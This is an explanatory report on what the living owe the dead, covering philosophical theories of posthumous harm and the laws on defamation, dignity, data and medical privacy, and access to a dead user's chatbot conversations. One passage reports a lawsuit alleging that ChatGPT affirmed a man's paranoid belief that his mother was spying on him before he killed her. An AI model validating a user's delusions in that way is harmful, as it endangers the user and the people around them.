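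Bowen (2022), in *The Interest Theory of Rights at the Margins*, distinguishes directed duties from duties that may not be directed. A person owes a directed duty to someone in particular, and breaking it wrongs that someone. Even if animals had no rights, people could still have a duty not to hurt them, for the animals' own sake. Similarly, there might be duties that concern the dead, and even exist for their sake, though nobody owes them *to* the dead. Ott's argument would then show only that breaking such a duty doesn't wrong the dead person. Something would still be lost, because on Bowen's account wronging a dead person is what makes it fitting for the living to feel resentment on that person's behalf.

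The sceptic will press the analogy at its weakest point. A living animal can be hurt, so it is easy to see what acting for its sake involves. Anyone who says we can also act for the tuner's sake has to explain what that means now that he is dead.

### Promises that outlast the person

One explanation is that it consists in what he was entitled to when he was alive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* describes a view that duties can outlast the person whose right created them. Some rights concern the future. The tuner acquired one when the caretaker made her promise, and from that moment she had a duty to do something later. His death ends the right, because no one is left to hold it. But the reasons behind the right still apply to the caretaker, who can still act on them, so her duty continues even if the tuner has no interests now.

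Thomas Pogge's example of a secret fits this view. Someone has an embarrassing secret that only a best friend knows, and strongly wants it kept. According to Pogge (2006), the friend's reason for silence may disappear if the person stops minding, but it persists if the person dies still minding. Consent given in life can work similarly. If a woman records her voice so that a hospital can make her a speech aid, she has permitted only that use, and her death doesn't extend the permission to other uses.

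It is hard to say what the surviving reasons are. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions general social reasons, such as protecting people's trust that others will keep promises. If those are the only reasons, the duty serves the living and merely happens to involve the tuner. If the main reason is that the caretaker gave *him* her word, Ott will ask how a fact about a man who no longer exists can oblige anyone. A defender can answer that even when both parties are alive, promises bind people because of what happened in the past. That is a fair answer, but it won't persuade someone who thinks promises matter only for what they do for people.

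A promise binds only the person who made it. The chatbot company promised the tuner nothing, so on this ground it has at most a duty not to help the caretaker break her promise. This ground supports wider duties when the dead person held a right against everyone, as people seem to hold a right not to be lied about.

Stemplowska's *Duties to the Dead* offers an argument that would bind strangers more directly and does not rely on posthumous harm, though she believes in it. Suppose someone secretly steals a novelist's manuscript from her publisher. Returning it would remove an obstacle to her becoming a published novelist, even if she had died in the meantime. Stemplowska thinks justice should take into account whether people get a fair chance at what they care about, since it is up to each person to judge what is worth caring about. So the injustice to the novelist continues after her death,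 and somebody can still reduce it. Stemplowska assumes that bystanders sometimes have duties to put right injustices they did not commit. If she is right, a company that learned how it had obtained the diaries might have to destroy them.

If the wishes of the dead count in this way, it may be hard to stop them counting too much. Lam (2019), in *The Invisible Hand from the Grave*, imagines a law that lets citizens write a "perpetual vote" into their wills, to be cast for their favoured party in every future election. The dead would not live under the governments they helped choose, and they could not learn anything new about the candidates. Stemplowska partly answers this worry by denying that every preference creates a duty. She would like her grown-up daughters to speak to her every week, but requiring it might restrict their freedom too much. By that standard the dead should not vote, but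 the tuner has a strong case, since burning some notebooks restricts nobody's life.

### The indirect view

Ernest Partridge denied that the dead can be harmed, but he thought it was still wrong to slander them or overturn their wills. He used Alfred Nobel as an example. Nobel cared about science, literature and peace, and he left his money to a prize because he expected later generations to respect his will as he respected other people's. If his family had spent the money on hospitals instead, reasoning that he could no longer care, Nobel's life would have gone exactly as it did. But the family would have weakened their own grounds for expecting anyone to respect their wills. If everybody reasoned like that, few people would make such bequests, and the living would lose both the benefits of those gifts and the comfort of being able to plan beyond their deaths.

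On the indirect view, people owe all duties concerning the dead to the living. The living include relatives and everyone who wants to be treated decently after their own death. This view makes good sense of Ott's own hard case, in which Susie has promised to look after Jane's children. Ott says that Susie must do so, but that she owes it to the children.

Partridge knew that people don't think like this when they keep a deathbed promise. They think "I owe it to poor George", and he regarded that as the right thing for them to think. The argument about wills and trust explains why a society should want its members to have such loyalties. So although he accepted talk of wronging the dead, he always justified it by what the living have at stake.

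The tuner's case is difficult for the indirect view. He left no relatives to upset, and only the caretaker knows about the promise, so if she sells the diaries quietly, nobody's trust in promises will fall. She will have broken her word to a dying man, but on that view it is hard to say who has grounds for complaint.

Its defenders can say that a practice of keeping promises to the dying is useless if people keep them only when somebody is watching, because the dying can never check. Many people expect to die alone, and they need caretakers who will burn the diaries even when they could safely sell them. This explains why it is good to be such a caretaker, but it doesn't quite explain what is wrong with this one sale, which doesn't change anyone else's prospects. Even if the explanation succeeds, it seems to be about the wrong people, because if the caretaker later feels ashamed, it will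 be about the tuner rather than about others who expect to die alone.

Dees argues that the view is too indirect to capture what people object to, and tests it with a case where there isn't yet a practice to protect. Tyrone dies in a car accident at 27. He was never keen on having children, but his mother wants a grandchild and orders doctors to retrieve his sperm. Almost nobody has thought about retrieving sperm from the dead, so she doesn't violate any general expectation. Dees adds that if the dead really have no interests, society should teach people to stop worrying about what happens after they die, rather than build institutions that encourage the worry.

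Partridge has a good reply to the second point. Nobel wanted science to flourish, and he could want that without any illusion that the prize would benefit him. The first point is also less damaging than it looks, at least once a case becomes public. People who read about Tyrone will form expectations about their own bodies. Likewise, if a company openly made chatbots from the diaries of people who died alone, every diarist would have a reason to worry. The indirect view therefore applies easily to large companies, because they affect so many people's expectations, and has most trouble with a single secret betrayal.

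### Commitments within a relationship

Most people who feel they owe something to a dead person loved that person, and it would be odd if that love made no difference to what they owe. Franchitti (2026), in *I Owe It To Her*, a paper in a student philosophy journal, argues that friends and partners commit themselves to each other's interests, and that both understand the commitment to continue if one of them dies. There may be no one left to hold the survivor to it, but the survivor still cares about those interests because they were the dead person's, and might, for example, bring purple flowers to the grave of someone who loved purple.

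On this account, the duty is directed towards the dead friend but does not require her to exist. It forbids neglect as well as betrayal, so it would be wrong to let a project she cared about collapse because nobody made a phone call. Franchitti says that the friend's interests continue after her death, which is open to Partridge's older objection that an interest with nobody to hold it is not an interest at all. Franchitti may not need the claim. A widower can be committed to finishing his wife's garden without supposing that she, or any interest of hers, still exists. It is harder to say what makes this commitment binding rather than just something he feels. Whatever does so presumably does not bind a son to a father who beat him.

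Nobody had a relationship like that with the tuner by the time he died, and a company never has one with anyone. If duties to the dead came only from love, the people with the fewest friends would have the least protection.

### Dignity

In *The posthumous dignity of dead persons*, the historian De Baets (2023) aims to protect all of the dead, including those with no friends. He describes the dead as past human beings and argues that they have no human rights, because only living people can have those, but that they do have a posthumous dignity the living ought to respect. As evidence, he points out that almost every society has funeral customs, all countries regulate burial, and the International Criminal Court treats outrages on the dignity of the dead as war crimes.

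De Baets holds that everyone owes respect to all the dead, but only certain people must actively protect a particular dead person, starting with family and friends and widening to executors, doctors, historians and the state. Under two duties in his proposed declaration, one on images and one on speech, people should weigh the privacy and reputation of the dead against the public interest before showing or commenting on them. These duties still allow criticism. He warns that overbroad laws protecting "the memory of the dead" can censor historians, so he favours a presumption of disclosure that grows stronger the longer ago the person died.

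The fading also helps with two of Ott's other objections. Ott points out that lawyers have a procedure for closing a dead person's estate but none for closing her interests, and that there are so many dead people (about 100 billion, according to De Baets) that nobody could avoid thwarting some of them. We can respect them all, in the sense of not treating any of them with contempt, but nobody could look after all their projects, and De Baets does not ask anyone to.

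De Baets's account applies easily to the chatbot company. The company, like everyone else, owes the tuner respect, and there is little public interest in a chatbot of him. But De Baets also says that the living attribute dignity to the dead, who do not have it in themselves, and that society gains because its members can then expect decent treatment when they die. Strictly speaking, he says, nobody can wrong the dead, and it would be more accurate to talk of duties *regarding* them. His account is therefore a version of the indirect view. It also shares a weakness with any account on which dignity is conferred. If a society stopped conferring dignity on people who die alone, De Baets would want to say that it was making a mistake about them, but it is not clear that he could. He insists that posthumous dignity belongs to all the dead without distinction, but that is a rule about how the living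 should attribute dignity, and it needs a separate justification.

### Memory and truth

None of these duties requires anyone to remember the dead, but the philosopher Avishai Margalit thinks that some people must. In *The Ethics of Memory*, he distinguishes the "thick" relations people have with family, friends and their own nation from the "thin" relations they have with strangers. Thick relations involve caring, and he holds that nobody can care about a person and forget them. A review from the Hoover Institution retells his example of an Israeli colonel who could not recall a soldier's name. The public took offence because it expects comrades in arms to care about each other. Margalit thinks strangers have no such duty, except that everyone should remember the victims of radical evil, since it attacks the humanity that all people share.

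So on Margalit's view nobody has to remember the tuner. That view depends on a sharp line between neighbours and strangers, which the theologian Miroslav Volf questions because in one Christian tradition every human being is a neighbour. Blustein, in *The Moral Demands of Memory*, gives three arguments for remembering, which differ in scope. The first is that duties of love and respect endure after a death, which applies mainly to those who had them before it. The second is reciprocity, since people who hope to be remembered should do their share of remembering. The third is that remembrance rescues the dead from insignificance, which seems to apply above all to people like the tuner, who have nobody left to remember them.

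It could also lead to the wrong result, because the company could say that its chatbot will rescue him from oblivion when he had asked for his papers to be burned. De Baets notes that some people leave instructions to destroy their papers because they don't want anyone to remember them. He accepts a duty of remembrance that people take on themselves, but rejects one imposed by a state or anyone else, partly because freedom of opinion includes the freedom not to hold or express a memory.

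A duty not to falsify the past is easier to defend, because it applies to anyone who chooses to speak about the past but doesn't require anyone to speak. Where somebody did the dead a grave injustice, there is also a positive duty to acknowledge it. The Stanford Encyclopedia argues that the reputation such victims deserve depends on others publicly acknowledging what happened to them and who did it. A memorial or an official apology can therefore fulfil a duty that outlasts the victims. Sceptics will object that only the people who build the memorial really change. This can be granted, because the argument is only that it becomes true of the victims that somebody has acknowledged them.

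### Digital remains

The tuner's diaries were on paper, but most people now leave similar records in email accounts, message histories and social media profiles. Several philosophers have asked whether these digital remains have a moral status of their own.

Carl Öhman and Luciano Floridi, in *An Ethical Framework for the Digital Afterlife Industry* (2018), compare the data people leave online when they die with human remains. In Floridi's philosophy, a person's information partly makes up the person, so "my data" is more like "my hand" than "my car", and the data left behind is a kind of informational corpse. Museums already follow codes that require them to treat bones with dignity even when nobody knows whose they were. Öhman and Floridi propose similar rules for companies that hold the data of the dead, which should not treat it merely as a means to profit. Their proposal is aimed at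 companies with no tie to the dead person.

Unlike a corpse, a message exists in several copies and is often half of a conversation with someone still alive. Much of the data people leave behind, such as a record of every time they unlocked a phone, is nothing like a body. Comparing data to human remains also doesn't explain why remains deserve respect. If they deserve it because the living attribute dignity to them, the data has only the status people choose to give it.

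Patrick Stokes is more concerned with deletion. In *Deletion as Second Death* (2015) he distinguishes the self, which experiences things and ends at death, from the person whom other people know and respond to. The person can persist to some degree in other people's lives, helped by a profile full of their photographs and jokes. Deleting the profile destroys some of what is left, so there is a moral reason to keep it, though other considerations can outweigh that reason. Friends may feel this loss when a company shuts down an old site. But a profile has no wishes of its own, and the person who made it may have wanted it deleted. Burning the diaries keeps faith with the tuner, yet Stokes's argument gives at least some reason not to burn them. His argument is better used to restrain companies and relatives who would delete a profile without asking than to override the wishes of the dead.

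Adam Buben worries about how survivors use the material they keep. In *Technology of the Dead* (2015), he contrasts remembering the dead, which involves accepting that they are gone, with using technology to replace them. A letter or film helps someone remember, but an interactive imitation can keep supplying the company and advice that the dead person once gave. Someone who relies on it for these may come to treat the person as a replaceable source of them. Buben's concern rules out this way of relating to the dead more than any particular product. It applies mainly to those who loved them, though a company that advertises such replacements encourages people to treat the dead this way.

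One reply is that people often replace the dead without wronging them. A widow who remarries has found a new companion, and few would call that an insult to her first husband. Buben could answer that she doesn't pretend her second husband is her first. Even so, the fault he describes may show that the survivor is shallow in some way, rather than wrong the dead person. The Common Reader's *What Do We Owe Our Dead?* draws a similar idea from Aristotle, that how people treat the dead reflects their own character. Someone could accept this and still agree with all of Ott's article.

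### How much a sceptic can accept

People who deny posthumous harm can still disagree about the caretaker's promise. James Stacey Taylor, who holds that nothing after a person's death can wrong them either, could say that she wronged the tuner if she never meant to burn the diaries, because then she deceived him while he was alive. If she meant it and changed her mind when the company made its offer, Taylor would have to find a living person with a complaint. Partridge would tell her to keep her word because of the needs of future diarists. Someone who thinks that duties can outlive rights can say that she is still bound because she promised and the tuner never released her, whether or not selling the diaries is bad for him.

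All of them can agree that the company must not pass off invented remarks as the tuner's own, since that deceives its customers. They disagree about who could give it permission to use the diaries at all. If people owe these duties only to the living, then the living can waive them, and in the tuner's case the company may not need any particular person's permission. If the caretaker's duty comes from what she promised him, only he could have released her from it, and he died without doing so.

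## What does the law protect for the dead themselves?

The piano tuner cannot go to court over his diaries, so any law that protects him has to let somebody else act in his place. Lawmakers disagree about whether to allow this. *Legal Cases on Posthumous Reputation and Posthumous Privacy* (2024), a comparison of court cases, opens with two contradictory quotations. One is a call to protect the good name of the dead, and the other is "The dead have no rights, and they suffer no wrongs." On reputation, English and American law mostly follows the second, while German and Chinese law is closer to the first.

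### Reputation at common law

Defamation is a false statement that damages someone's reputation. Under the common law, which English judges built up case by case and many other countries inherited, nobody can sue over the defamation of a person who was already dead. According to the Vermont Legislative Research Service's *Defamation of Deceased* (2025), the rule holds in England, Australia, Hong Kong and every US jurisdiction except Rhode Island.

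After Bradley Saari burned to death in his car, a broadcaster reported that his death was "drug-related". The administrator of his estate sued, alleging that the report was false. In *Saari v. Gillett Communications of Atlanta, Inc* (1990), the Georgia Court of Appeals held that the common law allowed no claim for defaming the dead, so it made no difference whether the report was true. The Volokh Conspiracy's *If a magazine lies about Prince having had AIDS* reaches the same conclusion about Prince's estate.

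Suppose a chatbot makes up a story that the ferry engineer once went to prison for fraud and tells it to a reader. If it had done this the day before the fire, he could at least have tried to sue the developer for libel. If it does this the day after the fire, nobody can sue on his behalf in England or almost anywhere in the United States. His wife may have claims of her own, for instance if the answer also damages her reputation, but those protect her, not him. In England, even a libel claim he had already started would have ended with his death. Easton notes in *Deathly lacuna* that this is true of no other kind of claim.

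The British Parliament considered changing the rule in 2012. Helen Goodman, an MP, proposed letting close relatives sue for up to a year after a death, and cited three cases in which statements about dead people had distressed their families. According to a Northern Ireland Assembly paper, the government replied that this was a matter for press standards and that the rule exists "because reputation is personal".

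That phrase could mean that a reputation matters only to someone alive to enjoy it. James Stacey Taylor would agree, but Pitcher and Feinberg would call that reasoning circular. It could also mean only that a claim over a damaged reputation belongs to one person, who cannot pass it on. Someone who believes in posthumous harm could accept this and still think the law leaves a real harm without a remedy.

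The rule's history favours the more modest reading. Herzog explains in *Defaming the Dead* that civil claims for wrongs such as injury or libel (torts) used to end when either side died. Criminal courts, however, did punish libels on the dead. When the Star Chamber tried Lewis Pickering for mocking a dead archbishop in verse, the judges reasoned that such libels provoke the dead person's family to revenge, so their concern was peace among the living. Defaming the dead can still be a crime in parts of the United States. Herzog thinks the dead have a case in tort as well. They can't suffer the distress that libel causes, but in his view some of the other interests libel law protects can survive them.

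Turley (2007), in a column also called *Defaming the Dead*, complains that the rule protects lies however "malicious, untrue or vile". His examples are recent claims that Queen Victoria was a lesbian, Abraham Lincoln a gay adulterer and Winston Churchill a murderous conspirator. These examples are awkward for his case, because historians need to be able to argue about Lincoln's private life without asking his descendants, and no witness can now settle the matter. That is a reason to stop protecting a dead person's reputation after some years, but it doesn't explain why there should be no protection in the first week after death.

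Rhode Island's statute is limited in this way. It allows a claim for damages only over a false statement in an obituary or similar account that appears within three months of the death. Few laws apply so specifically to the recently dead. An AI-written feature about the engineer might well count as a similar account, but it is less clear that a chatbot's one-line answer would.

### Dignity in Germany

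Gustaf Gründgens was a German actor who became director-general of the Prussian State Theatre under the Nazis. His former brother-in-law, Klaus Mann, wrote a novel, *Mephisto*, about an actor with a very similar career who betrays everything he believes in to get ahead. Gründgens died in October 1963. His adopted son and sole heir won an injunction against the book, and the publisher took the case to the Federal Constitutional Court.

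In its Mephisto decision, *BVerfGE 30, 173* (1971), the court distinguished two protections in the German constitution. The right to develop one's personality belongs only to the living, so Gründgens had lost it. But the constitution also makes human dignity inviolable, and the court thought that letting people belittle and denigrate a man after his death would be inconsistent with this. The state therefore still had a duty to protect Gründgens's dignity. The judges weighed that duty against artistic freedom and divided equally on the result, so the injunction stood.

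The lower court, the Federal Court of Justice, had reasoned partly that what the law allows after people die may affect them while they are alive. This is close to Partridge's argument about wills. The Constitutional Court called this consideration irrelevant to whether the personality right survives, and based the continuing protection on dignity alone. Its position resembles the view that a duty can outlast the person whose right created it. The court did not say that Gründgens could be harmed, and its reasoning did not depend on that.

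German courts have never fixed a number of years for this protection. In the Mephisto litigation, the Federal Court of Justice said that the need for it shrinks as memories of the dead person fade and interest in keeping the picture of their life undistorted declines. This can take a long time for a well-known artist. In 1989 the court protected the painter Emil Nolde, 33 years after his death, against forged watercolours with his name on them. A ferry engineer's protection would presumably fade sooner, though it would be strongest in the week after the fire.

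German law's protection of a dead person's dignity is strong in principle but narrow in practice. The former chancellor Helmut Kohl had confided his memories to a journalist who was supposed to draft his memoirs. When a book appeared without his approval, Kohl sued over 116 passages in it and asked for €5 million. He died before the case was over, and his widow continued it. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Unsuccessful constitutional complaints concerning the post-mortem personality right* (2022) explains why she lost there. Dignity always prevails over freedom of expression, without any weighing of the two, so the court reserves this protection for statements that degrade or humiliate a dead person in a particularly offensive way. The court accepted that false or distorted quotations can seriously injure a living person's rights, but after a death they are unlawful only if they reach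 that much higher threshold.

This matters for AI systems because they easily produce false quotations. If a feature invents a modest remark by the engineer about his love of the sea, he might have had a claim while alive, but the remark hardly degrades him now. The treasurer's faked confession is more likely to count as degrading, because the court protects the standing people acquire through their life's work, and honesty with other people's money was a large part of hers.

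The widow could still ask for an injunction, because that right had passed to her, but she could not have the €5 million. The Federal Court of Justice reasoned that such compensation exists mainly to give the victim satisfaction, which a dead man can no longer have. The Constitutional Court found nothing wrong with this. So German judges come close to applying the experience requirement when deciding whether to award money, even though they reject it when deciding whether a duty survives.

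In Germany, dead minors also get less protection than living ones. German law gives minors extra protection so that they can develop freely. IRIS Merlin, a legal newsletter of the European Audiovisual Observatory, reports that the Constitutional Court refused to extend this protection to a girl who had been killed, because she had no development ahead of her. The case, known as "Ehrensache", concerned a work based on her life.

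Different rules apply to the commercial use of a dead person's name or face. In 1999 the Federal Court of Justice ruled for Marlene Dietrich's daughter against a producer who had licensed the actress's name and image for merchandise and a special edition of a car. It held that the commercial part of a personality right passes to the heirs, who can claim damages but must respect what the dead person wanted or would have wanted. In a 2006 case about a website named after the actor Klaus Kinski, the court limited this commercial protection to ten years after death.

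Section 189 of Germany's Criminal Code also makes it a crime to disparage the memory of a dead person, with a maximum penalty of two years in prison. Prosecutors normally need a complaint from a close relative, except in some cases involving victims of the Nazis or of another tyranny. Courts require a gross insult, so an honest mistake by a chatbot would not be enough.

### Relatives as claimants in China

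Article 994 of China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, protects a dead person's name, likeness, reputation, honour, privacy and remains. If someone harms any of these, the spouse, children and parents may demand that the person responsible "bear civil liability", in China Justice Observer's translation of the *Civil Code of the People's Republic of China*. This can mean an order to stop, an apology or damages. If there is no spouse or child and the parents have died, other close relatives may sue instead.

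The article does not specify how many years the protection lasts. In practice, it lasts as long as there are close relatives to use it, which can be a long time. Mondaq's *Beyond Hepburn Time* reports a ruling against a business that had used the name "Hepburn" without permission, though Audrey Hepburn died in 1993. The court found that the use misled customers and infringed her interests.

Yu's *Approaches for Dealing with the “Natural Person” in the Chinese Legal System* describes how Chinese courts were already hearing disputes about the reputation of the dead before the Code. The Code does not make clear whose interest is at stake, because it refers to harm to something belonging to the dead person but gives the right to the relatives. China Daily (2025), in an article on AI avatars, presents it as protecting "the posthumous rights of the deceased". Cheng (2025) emphasises what relatives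 can do when somebody uses a dead person's likeness without consent. Both readings fit the text, and in most cases they lead to the same result. The result could differ if the relatives themselves paid for a humiliating avatar of the dead person, because they could waive the right if it is theirs.

China's internet regulator proposed rules on digital humans in April 2026. According to The Vibes' *Grieving Chinese woman finds comfort in AI avatar of late father*, the draft requires labels on AI-generated content, bans using personal data without authorisation to make deepfake replicas, and sets fines of 10,000 to 200,000 yuan. The fines would let the state act when no relative does.

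### Private information

A true statement can't be defamatory, but it can still reveal something the dead person kept secret. *Big Tech is Becoming the Executor of the Dead* (Bennett and Bennett, 2026) says that privacy rights in the United States generally expire at death. In the European Union, recital 27 of the GDPR excludes the dead from the regulation but lets each member state make its own rules about their data, and these rules differ a good deal.

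In France, Article 85 of the Data Protection Act lets people leave directions about whether companies should keep, delete or hand over their data after they die, and name someone to carry them out. If they leave none, their heirs can get the information they need to settle the estate, receive digital keepsakes and have accounts closed. Most people leave no directions, so the heirs' limited powers usually apply.

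Spain and Italy give survivors more control over a dead person's data. Spain's Organic Law 3/2018 lets relatives, partners and heirs see, correct or delete the data unless the person forbade it. Italy's privacy code lets someone exercise the dead person's GDPR rights if they have an interest of their own, are acting to protect the dead person, or have family reasons that deserve protection. Under the Italian code, a person can forbid this for online services, but only in a written statement that is specific and freely given. The ban cannot stop others from defending their property rights or a case in court.

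Denmark has the simplest rule, which applies the GDPR to a person's data for ten years after death. A company that wants to train a griefbot on a dead Dane's messages therefore needs a lawful basis, as it would if she were alive. The data protection regulator can enforce the rule even if no relative complains.

China's Personal Information Protection Law resembles the Spanish approach. Under Article 49, close relatives can access, copy, correct and delete a dead person's data, unless that person arranged something else while alive. China Daily notes that relatives may do this only for lawful and legitimate purposes. But this test applies to the relatives' own interests, and relatives who want to use a dead woman's letters for a griefbot may have a legitimate interest that conflicts with hers.

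### Medical confidentiality

Doctors have long accepted that they must keep a patient's secrets after the patient dies. The Declaration of Geneva, a modern successor to the Hippocratic oath, includes a promise to do so. In the United States, the privacy rule under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, protects a patient's records for 50 years after death. The executor, or anyone else with authority over the estate, can exercise most of the patient's rights over those records. Health care providers may tell relatives who helped with the patient's care what is relevant to their part in it, unless the providers know that the patient would have objected. Families cannot sue under HIPAA itself, but the Department of Health and Human Services enforces it and can impose fines.

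Until 2013 the protection had no end date. The department introduced the 50-year limit because archivists and biographers were struggling to find anyone who could authorise access to old records. It explained that after about two generations, living people would have little privacy interest left in them. This reasoning is almost purely the indirect view, since the department based the period on survivors' needs and said little about the patient.

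An English case fits that view less well. Pauline Bluck's daughter had died in hospital, and Bluck wanted her hospital records, but the daughter's widower refused to agree. In 2007 a tribunal held that the hospital's duty of confidence had survived the death, so Bluck could not get the records under freedom of information law. Yet under English law a newspaper could have published lies about the daughter. The relationship makes the difference, because only the hospital, not the newspaper, had accepted her confidences, much as only the caretaker, not the chatbot company, had made the tuner a promise.

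People now tell chatbots things they might once have told only a doctor. HIPAA applies to healthcare providers, insurers and the firms that work for them, so it generally doesn't cover what someone types into a consumer chatbot. If the ferry engineer told his doctor about his drinking, that would stay confidential for 50 years after his death, but it's much less certain what would happen to the same confession in his ChatGPT history.

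### A dead user's chatbot conversations

American law on this grew out of disputes about email. The federal Stored Communications Act forbids providers to release the contents of messages without consent. *Estate Planning* (2018), a note in the Harvard Law Review, reports that the highest court in Massachusetts held in *Ajemian v. Yahoo!* (2017) that a dead man's personal representatives could give that consent for him. The ruling allowed Yahoo to release the emails but did not settle whether it had to.

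Many states have since adopted versions of the Uniform Law Commission's *Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act* (2015), which is meant to give executors access while respecting what users expected to stay private. An instruction the user gave through a company's online tool usually takes priority over one in a will or similar record. Under the Utah Code's *Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act*, either kind of instruction overrides contrary terms of service unless the user accepted those terms by a separate, deliberate act. The Tennessee Code's *Disclosure of Content of Electronic Communications of Deceased User* lets an executor obtain the contents of messages only if the user consented or a court orders it, and requires a written request, a death certificate and proof of authority.

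The default depends on whether conversations with a chatbot are "electronic communications" in this sense. If they are, they stay closed unless the user consented or a court intervenes. If they are more like documents in an online folder, the model act makes the company disclose them to the executor unless the user objected or a court says otherwise. The usual reasons for secrecy don't settle the question. Unlike an email, a chatbot conversation has no other correspondent whose secrets would be revealed, but people may be franker with a chatbot precisely because nobody is at the other end. It seems safer to treat the conversations as closed, since an executor who needs them can ask a court.

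German heirs have stronger rights. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice gave the parents of a 15-year-old girl killed by a train access to her Facebook account, where they hoped to learn whether she had died by suicide. The court held that her contract with Facebook had passed to them, just as letters and diaries do. The same reasoning seems to cover a chatbot account.

Company policy often decides the matter before any court does. OpenAI's *Deleting your ChatGPT account*, in the version current in November 2026, says that people dealing with an account holder's death can ask support staff to delete the account, even without access to the account holder's email. Staff review each request. The article describes no procedure for giving relatives copies of the conversations. Deletion is permanent, so whoever asks first could destroy something that another relative wanted to read or that the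 dead person wanted kept. Bennett and Bennett report that Microsoft used to release account data to families who showed a death certificate, but now requires a subpoena or court order before it will consider a request.

Access to a dead user's chats is already an issue in litigation. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after months in which ChatGPT had affirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Her estate sued OpenAI that December. *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) reports that, according to the lawsuit, OpenAI declined to give the estate his full chat history. Some of the conversations are public only because Soelberg had posted videos of himself scrolling through them.

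The laws for executors would not help Adams's estate, because they serve the estate of the account holder. Soelberg's estate has brought a separate federal case over his suicide, and a judge allowed it to continue in April 2026, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The ruling was about the overlap between the two lawsuits, not who may read the chats. Soelberg may still be owed some privacy, but his victim's family has a strong reason to want to know what the chatbot told him about her. A court can inspect the logs and release only the relevant parts, which is better than leaving the decision to the company being sued.

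### Protecting the dead without agreeing about harm

| Law | Who can act | For how long | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-law defamation | Nobody | Not applicable (three months for obituaries in Rhode Island) | None (damages in Rhode Island) |
| German protection of dignity | Heirs, close relatives or someone the person chose | No fixed period; fades with memory | Injunction, but no compensation for the insult |
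| German commercial rights | Heirs | Ten years | Injunction and damages |
| German criminal law | Prosecutors, usually after a relative complains | No fixed period | Fine or up to two years in prison |
| China's Article 994 | Spouse, children and parents, then other close relatives | While such relatives survive | Order to stop, apology or damages |
| French data law | A person named in the directions, or heirs | No general period | Carrying out the directions; limited access or closure |
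| Spanish and Italian data law | Relatives and others with a recognised interest | No general period | Access, correction or deletion |
| Danish data law | The regulator, and in some cases relatives | Ten years | Orders and penalties under the GDPR |
| US health privacy rule | The federal health department | 50 years | Fines and corrective measures |
| US digital-asset laws | Executor | While administering the estate | Disclosure, usually with consent or a court order |

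Lawmakers can agree on most of these rules even if they disagree about whether the dead can be harmed. A hedonist can support the 50-year rule because it reassures patients and spares their families, and a follower of Feinberg can support it because the patient wanted privacy. The German court did not have to decide when Gründgens was worse off, just as judges decide cases about the living without a theory of well-being.

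The disagreement returns when survivors want something the dead person did not. French law puts the dead person's directions first, and the Dietrich ruling binds heirs to her wishes, so both treat those wishes as more than a means of comforting the family. The Chinese data law defers to arrangements people made while alive, but Article 994 has no similar clause, and a family's consent may be all that a griefbot company needs, which fits the indirect view.

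These laws differ in how well they protect people who leave no family. Under Article 994, nobody could sue on the treasurer's behalf. In Germany, she would have needed to choose someone in advance to act for her, and few people expect to need a defender against a forged confession. In Denmark, recordings of her voice would remain personal data for ten years after her death, so the regulator could in principle act against a company that cloned her voice.

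Governments could use public enforcement to censor the living in the name of the dead, a danger De Baets warned about. China has separate laws protecting its official heroes and martyrs, which prosecutors can enforce. In 2022 a court there sentenced the journalist Luo Changping to seven months in prison for mocking Chinese soldiers who froze to death in the Korean War. A regulator who can stop companies from exploiting private data for ten years threatens historians much less, and could still protect people like the treasurer and the tuner.

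## What may bereaved families claim in their own right, and for how long?

The treasurer and the piano tuner left no family, but the ferry engineer left a wife, parents and a brother. The missing subject problem does not arise for his relatives, because they are alive. If the feature, the video or the chatbot gives his wife nightmares, even a hedonist will agree that this is bad for her.

Relatives often act in two roles at once. They can speak for the dead person, as Marlene Dietrich's daughter did when she defended her mother's name. In that role, the dead person's wishes limit what they may do. They can also complain on their own behalf. A widow who complains for herself need not show that anyone owes her husband anything, but her interests compete with those of other living people, such as passengers who want to know why a ferry caught fire.

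The most obvious of these interests is avoiding distress, but publicity about the dead can also harm their relatives in other ways. If the feature mentions that the engineer had Huntington's disease, readers learn that any child of his has an even chance of inheriting it. A false claim that his wife helped him hide his drinking would damage her own reputation, and a false claim that he caused the fire could cost her the insurance money.

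Control over mourning is harder to define. Relatives usually decide who hears the news first, what happens at the funeral and which photograph goes on the coffin. The editor's video of the engineer thanking his crewmates would take a similar decision away from his wife, who might have wanted to thank them herself.

### Photographs of a death

Vincent Foster, deputy counsel to President Clinton, died in 1993. Five investigations concluded that he had shot himself. Allan Favish, a lawyer who doubted their findings, used the Freedom of Information Act to request photographs of the body. He argued that Foster's family had no privacy at stake, because privacy means control over information about oneself and the photographs contained none about the family.

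The US Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *National Archives and Records Administration v. Favish* (2004). The relatives wanted peace of mind for themselves, not protection for Foster's reputation, which the Court said would have raised different considerations. His sister had sworn that a photograph already leaked to the press gave her nightmares and kept her awake picturing his last seconds. The Court also pointed out that a requester's identity generally doesn't matter under the Act, so without a family privacy right, murderers could obtain pictures of their victims.

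A public interest could still outweigh the family's. When someone wants the pictures to expose official misconduct, the Court required evidence that would lead a reasonable person to believe the misconduct might have happened. Favish had only suspicion. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Dead weight balance* calls the ruling painful for reporters, who often have to follow leads before they know whether they are sound. This objection is serious because a photograph may be the only evidence of a botched investigation, but it has less force in Foster's case, where five inquiries had already reached the same conclusion.

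*Favish* concerns government records, so it would not stop anyone from generating a picture of Foster's body. But the reasoning is relevant to synthetic likenesses, especially in an earlier case that the Court cited. In 1991 a judge refused to give the New York Times a tape of the Challenger astronauts' last words, because hearing the voices would cause their families pain. NASA had already released a transcript, so the ruling withheld only the sound of the voices. A cloned voice reading that transcript would presumably cause the families similar pain.

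### Grief and the press in Strasbourg

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg decides whether governments have violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 8 of the Convention protects private and family life, and Article 10 protects freedom of expression. When a national court restrains a publisher to protect a family, the Court has to weigh these two rights against each other.

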